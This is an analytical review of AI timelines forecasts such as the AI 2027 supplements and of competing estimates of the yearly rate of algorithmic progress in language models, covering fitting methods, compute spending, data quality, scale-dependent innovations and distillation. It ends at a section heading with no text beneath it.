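In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of its supplements, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

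They used two methods, neither based on counting FLOP. One extends the trend in time horizon, which is the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, and they assumed that horizons doubled every 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours. Reaching that would take about 16 doublings, or six years at a constant rate, so a superhuman coder would arrive in 2031.

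But Lifland also gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case, the same 16 doublings take only about three years. AI help with the research shortens the wait further, and his median from this method was August 2027. The forecast therefore depended more on the assumption about whether doubling times would shrink than on any measured rate of progress.

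The other method starts from the date when models match the best humans on RE-Bench, probably 2026, and adds time for what the benchmark leaves out. Lifland's central guesses included 18 months for longer tasks, 6 for working without automatic feedback and 3 for large codebases. All his additions total about three and a half years at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch put the total at more than six years. Their median was 2032, compared with December 2028 for Lifland. After allowing for factors outside both models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, both later than the scenario's 2027.

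Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that in 2024 half of AI progress came from algorithms and half from compute, and that AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. With compute growing at its usual pace, overall progress would be (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 times as fast. This calculation has no obvious place for V3's training cost.

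In May 2025, Lifland revised both methods in response to criticism. The median for the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median for the other method moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest cause was better modelling of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the first method and 8 to the second. He also raised the share of progress due to algorithms from 50% to 55%, but this made the dates only one and three months earlier, respectively. Later, he and Jurkovic found a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up progress along the way. In their example, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06 times instead of the intended 1.87. The bug had shifted the median by about nine months.

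### The proposed bet on algorithmic progress

A critic in the comments on *AI 2027* calculated that its models implied algorithmic progress of about 4.6x a year, and offered to bet against it. The critic thought efficiency had never improved that fast for much longer than a year and a half, and wanted to measure progress from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model designed to make the best use of its training compute.

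Another commenter objected that the critic's benchmarks were poor measures of usefulness in programming, and proposed GPT-4 as the starting point. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a model from early 2025 should match it with a tenth of the compute. The commenter argued that DeepSeek's V3 had already more or less settled this version of the bet. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and V3 about 3.4 × 10²⁴, and V3 was clearly better at programming.

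The critic did not accept this. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a sixth of its compute, but progress of 3.5x a year should have cut the compute needed ninefold over that time, and 4.6x a year fourteenfold. The critic also considered GPT-4 an inefficient baseline and suspected that DeepSeek had trained V3 on other models' outputs.

A sixfold saving in 21 months is about 2.8x a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's trend. This is a lower bound for these two models, because V3 was better than GPT-4 and a model only as good as GPT-4 would have needed less compute. The two sides disagreed about how much to add for the difference in quality, which can't be determined from the FLOP counts. V3 is therefore consistent with a trend of 3x or more a year but doesn't establish one of 4.6x.

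Winning the bet would not have refuted the forecast, either. The critic inferred the 4.6x figure, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic had extrapolated overall progress, which includes growth in compute. The assumed help from AI researchers does depend heavily on algorithms. When the second commenter ran the code without that help, the median moved from about the end of 2028 to March 2031. Much slower algorithmic progress would therefore have delayed the forecast considerably, but not indefinitely.

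### Forecasters' own dates

Forecasters often adjust a model's output by judgement, so their dates can change independently of the model. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI over time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, explains his changes in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, by the podcast host Wiblin (2026), reports the date from a wider group, the forecasters on the public site Metaculus.

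| Forecast | Before | After | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland: AGI | 2035 (mid-2024) | 2032 (December 2024) | Early results from the timelines model; high RE-Bench scores |
| Kokotajlo: AGI | 2027 (January 2025) | 2028 (February 2025) | Gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| Lifland: AGI | 2032 | 2031 (April 2025) | Results from the timelines model |
| Lifland: AGI | 2031 | 2033 (July 2025) | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools slowed programmers |
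| Kokotajlo: AGI | 2028 | End of 2029 (August 2025) | Largely agreed with Greenblatt's arguments |
| Greenblatt: full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% (January 2025) | 15% (August 2025) | No unusually fast progress in 2025 |
| Greenblatt: the same by the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% | As above |
| Metaculus: AGI | July 2031 (start of 2025) | November 2033 (a year later) | None given by the site |
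| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 (March 2025) | Unchanged (September 2025) | – |

Kokotajlo's February change is the clearest evidence against a DeepSeek effect. He had kept a median of 2027 since late 2022, but moved it to 2028 the month after R1 came out. His main reason was the argument behind the benchmarks-and-gaps method. He added that events such as "the pretraining slowdown", the disappointing gains from larger pretraining runs, had probably shaped his intuitions. If he had taken V3 as a sign that algorithms were improving faster than expected, that alone would have moved his date earlier.

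Reasoning models led Greenblatt to lengthen his forecast. At the start of 2025, he thought companies might make very fast progress by greatly expanding reinforcement learning on programming tasks. In that case, models might have had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person eight hours by August. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, he predicted that its 50% horizon would be about 2.75 hours and wrote that more than six hours would indicate unusually fast progress. METR measured the horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

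Horizons had still doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with a historical average of 210. But Greenblatt thought a single jump with OpenAI's release of o3 might explain the acceleration. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days, which would bring models to 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years. Automating research engineering would probably take around two years more. That left little time for full automation by the start of 2029, so he cut his probability for that date most. He also suspected that GPT-5 was not built on a much better pretrained model, which he took as a sign that pretraining was bringing weaker returns.

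Wiblin explains the mood of 2025 in similar terms. He attributes the enthusiasm early in the year to o1 and o3, and the later pessimism to what people learned about such models. Training on mathematics and programming did not carry over well to messier tasks such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from letting models think for longer. Companies couldn't keep multiplying that thinking time, which costs money on every question. Wiblin is unsure of this explanation, because developers had previously found something new to scale whenever one method ran out.

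The Metaculus date moved later by more than two years, but Wiblin gives only its values at the start and end of the year, so it is unclear whether forecasters reacted to DeepSeek in January and then changed their minds. Even a sudden move that month would be hard to interpret, because forecasters could have been responding to R1's low training cost, its reasoning ability, or both.

Anthropic's forecast did not change. According to Redwood Research, the company told the American government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September that this was still roughly its view. This fits Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend, because an expected result gives no reason to change a forecast.

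### Would cheaper training reduce spending on compute?

DeepSeek's low costs could also have affected forecasts by changing how much compute companies bought. In early 2025, many commentators expected developers to need fewer chips, but Epoch AI predicted that spending would rise in absolute terms and as a share of the economy.

Epoch AI gave two reasons why better algorithms could raise spending on AI compute. They make a training run of any given size produce a better model, which makes very large runs more worthwhile. They also make AI services cheaper, so customers use more of them. Epoch AI expected the increase in use to outweigh the fall in price, raising total spending, because AI could substitute for human labour across much of the economy. It noted that spending on AI compute had already grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly.

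Epoch AI also described how the prediction could fail. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of American GDP by 2000 as computing became cheaper, then declined once most people had the machines they wanted. Spending on AI would rise and decline in the same way if AI stalled at the level of chatbots.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the compute supplement to *AI 2027*, also projected rapid growth, with worldwide spending on AI data centres rising from $270 billion in 2024 to $400 billion in 2025 and $1 trillion in 2027. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold, which together would increase the world's AI compute about 2.25-fold a year. He also expected the leading company's share of that compute to grow by half each year, so its own compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

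Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 4.4-fold in a year, from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is faster than Dean projected for the leading company. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

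The commentators who expected spending to fall were wrong. But spending was already growing quickly before V3, so the figures don't show that better algorithms caused the rise. For a compute-centric forecast, whether spending rose or fell matters more than why. If leading developers had used a sixfold gain in efficiency to cut their training compute sixfold, their effective compute would have stayed the same, and the gain would not have brought new capabilities any sooner.

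## How fast is algorithmic progress, on the estimates made since?

The estimate of 3x a year that forecasters adopted in early 2025 comes from a March 2024 Epoch AI study by Anson Ho and colleagues. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Ho's team based the estimate on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. The team measured performance by how well a model predicts text and excluded post-training.

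Later estimates use newer models and tests of what models can do. Their central figures range from about 3x to nearly 60x a year. Much of the spread comes from the choice of method, since researchers have obtained estimates between 3x and 20x from a single dataset.

### Fitting a line at a fixed capability

The more direct method measures catch-up progress. The researcher picks a benchmark score, lists in order of release the models that reach it, and keeps only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. If the line falls by one order of magnitude a year, algorithmic progress is 10x a year.

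In late 2025 Aaron Scher applied this method to about 80 models released since March 2023. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose index averages ten benchmarks. He fitted a separate line at every fifth point on the index. The median line gave 16x a year, and an average of the lines, weighted by his own judgement, gave 57x. Epoch AI lists his overall estimate as 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

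Each line rests on very few models:

| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8.6x |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210x |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16.5x |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000x |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2.1x |

The line at 45 points begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less. Scher acknowledged that nobody had improved algorithms tenfold in that week. This line also accounts for much of the difference between his two results. Without it, the weighted average falls from 57x to about 25x.

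Short intervals make the problem worse, because converting a saving to a yearly rate compounds the saving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a saving of 5¹², or about 240 million times, over a year.

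### The objection to Scher's reference models

A commenter on Scher's analysis argued that his result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people thought Meta and xAI had used more compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a large advance on theirs, as DeepSeek-V3 did compared with Llama. The commenter wanted separate rates for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

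In reply, Scher repeated the analysis without either model. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. He also pointed to three lines that contained neither model and still gave 16x to 26x a year. The commenter then withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, but still thought the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered.

The commenter also thought that newer models had advantages that Scher's figures wrongly counted as efficiency. Developers may have tuned the newer models to the benchmarks, and many of these models reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. One of Scher's comparisons shows the effect of reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with an eleventh of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of about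 47x a year. But the newer model generated about 60 million tokens while taking the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and cost roughly ten times as much to run. Reasoning doesn't explain all of the reduction in training compute, though, because the two models were also close in ability before post-training.

By the end, Scher and the commenter disagreed little about the rate. DeepSeek had trained V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index, with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later, in September 2026, the least compute needed to train a model that reached 65 would be a twentieth of that. The commenter predicted about a thirteenth. Both thought 3x a year was too low for catch-up progress, and the commenter's objections are mainly a reason to prefer the median of 16x to the average of 57x.

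### Fitting a model of capability, compute and time

The other method assumes an equation that relates a model's capability to its training compute and release date, then fits it to all the models at once. Epoch AI's 2024 study used this method and assumed that algorithms improve at a constant exponential rate.

The main difficulty is that compute and algorithms improved together. A model from 2025 usually has both more compute and better methods than one from 2022, so it's hard to separate their effects with a simple fit.

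Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first needed one scale for old and new models, which rarely take the same tests. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model should score 50% when the two are equal, and more as its capability rises above the difficulty. With different units, this is the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They then assumed:

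capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models within a family, such as the small, medium and large versions of Llama 2. Meta trained these with the same methods, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k over three Llama families was 0.168. They used this value to calculate b for every model, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones.

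The last step converts this rise of 0.297 units a year into compute. A developer with unchanged methods would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute to gain the same capability, so algorithmic progress is about 6x a year. The most capable models improved by a total of 0.55 units a year, so algorithms contributed slightly more than half. Because this estimate follows the leading models, it comes closer to measuring frontier progress than Scher's does.

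The weak point is k, which was estimated from twelve models from one company. The first two Llama families give 5x and 4x a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Its larger versions gained less from their extra compute, so more of the general improvement counts as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed. With the uncertainty within each family included, the results range from 1x to 50x a year.

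They also tried other ways of analysing the same data:

- They estimated k from all models instead of from families, which gave 2.7x a year. They expected this to be too low, because models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms, and the fit attributes some of that advantage to compute.
- They fitted compute and release date in a single regression, which gave 20x, with an interval of 7x to 40x. Here the fit has to divide the credit between two quantities that rose together.
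- They fitted lines at fixed capabilities, as Scher did. The median was 10x, but individual lines ranged from 2x to 400x.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon instead. Using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they estimated that a model's horizon rises roughly as training compute to the power 0.454. If horizons double every seven months, they grow 3.3-fold a year, and compute alone would have to grow 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14-fold, a year to match that. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so algorithmic progress would account for the remaining factor of roughly 3.5.

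This estimate includes gains from post-training, which the 2024 study left out, and it concerns work that people might pay for. But the exponent comes from only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred the horizon for most of those models from other benchmarks.

### Prices and reasoning models

Researchers can also study how quickly AI becomes cheaper to use, which doesn't require guessing about secret training runs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token at the time. Their largest sample had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of a given score fell 5x to 10x a year.

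Part of that fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at openly available models, which should sell at close to cost because any company can host them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3x a year as algorithmic progress.

This is progress in running models, which can differ from progress in training them. For example, a developer can cut running costs by training a smaller model for longer, which raises training compute. The rate also depended heavily on the score. Before the adjustments, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7 for the lowest, so an average across all bands may not describe any of them well.

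In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from a single advance, the first reasoning models. By their estimate, these models performed as well on GPQA and a set of competition mathematics problems as conventional models would have with about ten times the training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the group's research, compares the gain on some benchmarks to the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

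The tenfold gain is a single step, so a forecast can't use it as a yearly rate. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A single step would have raised capability once and then left it rising at its old pace, so the faster pace suggests that reasoning training kept producing gains. The index doesn't show how much of these gains came from better methods and how much from additional compute.

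| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Central yearly rate | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Accuracy in predicting text | 3x | 1.5–64x, with updated data |
| Scher, 2025 | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | 16x | 2–200x, around his overall guess of 20x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability score from 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1–50x |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon | 3.5x | 1.9–37x |
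| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark score (cost of use) | 3x | 1.5–6.8x on GPQA Diamond |

### Faults that the estimates share

The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction. Epoch AI reports that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho said the argument could be "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

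In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated the effects of compute, release period and developer together. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom.

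After allowing for these differences, Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the field had become 7.5 times as efficient between the study's earliest and latest periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so efficiency grew roughly 3.5x a year. The estimate excludes gains that individual companies made by improving their private methods.

Their data also show why fixed-capability lines tend to be steep. Among ten major developers, the least compute used to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell fiftyfold in about two years, or around 7x a year. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold, or around 90x a year. Such lines follow the most efficient model of each period, so when models vary this much, adding more of them produces more extreme records, even if typical methods improve no faster. Scher recognised that errors in the compute estimates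 can also create false records.

Benchmark tuning may also exaggerate progress, since developers may improve their models' performance on the tests more than on the work the tests represent. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, which their equation treats as equivalent to about twice the compute. The difference was not statistically significant. Even if it is real, it would inflate an estimate by that factor only once, not every year.

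Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer evidence in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* that progress depends on the task. They estimated the best accuracy a developer could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute, and tested whether these limits, when fitted to earlier models, held for later ones. The limits held well on four of six benchmarks, but later models kept exceeding them in mathematics. Stable limits are hard to reconcile with efficiency improving severalfold each year on every kind of task.

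An estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low if it leaves out the gains from post-training, and too high if it counts those gains but omits the compute spent on them. Scher thought the omitted compute was less than a tenth of pretraining compute for most of the models he studied, though xAI used much more for Grok 4. Few developers publish these figures, so researchers have no good estimate of the trend for post-training alone. Anthropic has informally estimated 3x a year, without explaining the figure.

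### Ho's best guess and later figures

In February 2026, Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI and checked them against individual pairs of models. One pair was GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI trained both with about the same amount of compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

To turn the higher score into a rate, Ho looked at how MMLU scores had risen with pretraining compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then worked out how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. Spread over the years between the two models, the compute saving is between 2x and 5x a year. This range is wide even over such a long interval, since 2x a year for five years is a 32-fold saving and 5x a year is more than 3,000-fold.

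Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, counting all training compute including post-training, was 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He didn't derive it from a formula, and joked that it might change from day to day. Multiplying 3x for pretraining by Anthropic's 3x for post-training gives about the same number, but Anthropic's figure is too informal to support his guess.

Ho's guess was higher than his earlier informal estimate, which Eli Lifland had recorded. Ho had then attributed about half of AI progress to better algorithms. With training compute growing 4.5x a year, that meant another 4.5x a year from algorithms. Lifland's own best guess at the time was 6.3x.

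The evidence supports algorithmic progress of several times a year but is too weak to tell 3x from 10x, and the difference greatly affects forecasts. If a target requires six orders of magnitude more effective compute and physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year, reaching it would take about four years at Ho's central rate of algorithmic progress, nearly nine at 2x a year, and under three at 50x. These estimates also assume that the leading developers gain as much from algorithmic progress as those catching up.

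Epoch AI's research list, which runs to September 2026, contains no newer estimate of the rate. Other publications still draw on the older studies but differ in which numbers they use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions an estimate of 6x but uses 3x to be conservative, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3x to 60x. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the usual statistical model because the gains have been larger in larger training runs.

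In October 2026, Tadepalli combined four earlier estimates into a rate of 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. He wanted to know how efficiently AI systems could run as researchers, so he gave half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' price-based figure. He split the rest equally among Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, an estimate for image recognition, and a figure of 1.1x a year for improvements that work equally well at any scale. Without the 1.1x figure, the same weights would give about 3x. Tadepalli's lower number comes from his choice and weighting of older studies, so it is not evidence that progress slowed during 2026.

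## How much of the measured progress depends on compute and data?

The formula for effective compute multiplies training compute by a separate factor for algorithms. The formula is valid only if a better method reduces the compute needed by the same proportion in small and large training runs. If the reduction is greater in large runs, some of the measured algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute, and would slow if that growth slowed. The algorithmic factor also includes the effect of better training data, which has little to do with algorithms in the ordinary sense.

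### Parallel and non-parallel scaling curves

A scaling curve plots capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. A better training method shifts the curve to the left because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If the method halves the compute needed at every scale, the whole curve shifts by the same distance. Forecasters can then treat any training run that uses the new method as equivalent to a run with twice the compute under the old one.

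Some methods also make the curve steeper, so the gap between the old and new curves widens as compute grows. These scale-dependent innovations save a larger factor of compute in larger training runs, so no single multiplier describes the saving.

Researchers usually study this with a model's loss, its error in predicting text. As compute C grows, the loss falls towards a floor:

loss − floor = A × C^(−α)

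Here α sets how fast the loss falls. Finding the compute at which an old and a new method reach the same loss gives the saving:

saving ∝ C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

If the two values of α are equal, the exponent is zero and the saving is constant. If the new method has the larger α, the saving grows with compute.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an α of 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, the design that most language models used before the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a Transformer compares the tokens in a passage directly. By the formula, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

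The measured savings fit this pattern. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. (A revised version of the study puts the first figure at 7.9.)

### How two changes could explain most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, which implies that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first tested individual improvements by replacing one modern component at a time with an older one in a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

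Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the step that transforms each neuron's output, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The two largest savings, about 1.9x each, came from moving the step that rescales the network's internal values and from using a better optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters.

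Multiplying even these modest savings overstates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, while multiplying the losses from reverting each component alone gave 3.43. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

At the scale of these experiments, all the tested changes since the LSTM together gave a 7.9x saving. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised this to 76x, which left a gap of about 290x.

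Scale dependence explains most of the gap. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute used for 2023, the fitted curves show that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between parameters and data saves a further 3.7x. Developers had followed a 2020 rule under which a tenfold increase in compute made the model 5.4 times as large but increased its data only 1.9-fold. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that they should increase the two roughly equally, and the old rule becomes less efficient as scale increases.

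The other changes contribute 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The switch to the Transformer and the new rule account for 88% of this total, measured in orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small innovations, or errors in their fitted curves could explain the remaining 6.5-fold difference from Epoch AI's estimate.

The extrapolation errors could be large. The biggest Transformer runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷. An earlier version of the study extended the curves to 10²³ FLOP, about 100,000 times the compute of the largest run, and found a total gain of more than 20,000x. In the revised version, changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% moves the 2023 total to between 485x and 35,860x, even with performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed. Few researchers have tuned LSTMs at scale, so better tuning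 might also narrow the difference. The total is therefore very uncertain, but the same two changes dominated in all these variations.

Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the developer's efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of dense Transformers. A forecaster who states the compute requirement in terms of Transformers should not count the growing gain over LSTMs as progress towards meeting it.

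Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the study's curves to estimate how much efficiency would have improved without larger training runs. With compute growing as it did historically, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, and the doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of 7. Most of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer.

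The switch to Transformers can't explain the fast rates that Scher and others found among models released since 2023, because nearly all of those models are Transformers. Mixture of experts may explain part of those rates. Forethought cites one study that found a saving of 7x at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20x at 10²⁰. The studies differ on the size of the saving, but both found that it grows with compute, and both figures are well above the constant 2x that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

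### The contribution of better data

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, observed that model designs had changed little. If algorithmic efficiency improved 10x a year, his best guess, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. V3 has a better design, but he found it hard to see how the differences could account for a factor of a million. He thought better data and methods whose benefits depend on scale were both important explanations.

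For the role of data, he drew on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2. Millidge considers their architectures and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba gave Qwen3 large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions, chosen to develop the skills that benchmarks measure. Millidge also notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, which he estimates came mostly from AI developers.

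Millidge acknowledged that he had no detailed evidence, and proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe and a public dataset. They then trained combinations of the recipes and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

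Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest recipe and dataset improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, well below the 44x obtained by multiplying the two separate savings. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had also shown that savings measured separately overstate the combined gain.

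Gundlach and colleagues credit architecture, while Patel and Han credit data, partly because their experiments measured different things. The first measured loss on a fixed dataset, and the second measured test scores. Textbook-like data can greatly improve a model's answers to exam questions without making it much better at predicting ordinary web text. Patel and Han also started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest architectural change.

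Their result may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to help small models most, because small models have little capacity to waste on poor text. Developers of large models need so much text that strict filtering would force them to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites research that found filtering became less useful as compute grew, until using all the data worked best. Many changes to model design also help mainly by keeping very large training runs stable, a benefit that small experiments can't reveal.

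Steven Byrnes, who doubts the fast estimates, attributes a large share of the measured progress to data in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the learning algorithm have cut the compute needed by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checked his view against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier.

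Byrnes suggested that this 600-fold fall in cost could consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from better use of the chips and 8x from better data. He chose the factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. If they are right, the FLOP needed fell about 40-fold, or 1.7x a year, because only the better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations.

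Byrnes also warned that some efficiency gains only offset problems caused by scaling up. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. The company buys more chips, communication delays lower the figure to 40%, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The engineers have made training 1.5 times as efficient, but a forecaster who already assumed the new chips would run at 60% would count part of that gain twice by adding it separately.

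### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation can appear to greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train.

Training compute covers only a model's own final run, so this figure for DistilBERT leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, BERT. If BERT took 100 units of compute, the two models together took 103, so reaching this level of ability for the first time took no less compute than before. The same omission applies to the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and to small models trained on synthetic data that a larger model wrote.

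A developer can use one teacher model for many students and also sell access to it, so assigning part of the teacher's compute to each student would require a rule for dividing it. Outsiders couldn't apply such a rule, because developers rarely disclose which models they used as teachers.

Distillation contributes mainly to catch-up progress. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can help developers reproduce the resulting abilities with less compute, but, as Epoch AI explains, it doesn't let them surpass those abilities with another 10²⁵ FLOP. Byrnes thinks distillation is also the main reason that running a model of fixed quality has become about 3x cheaper each year. Small models improve as developers distil them from better large models.

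Ho was not sure that distillation and data explain all of the measured rate. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. But models had improved considerably over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale-dependent methods but not by better data.

### How much compute does it take to find better methods?

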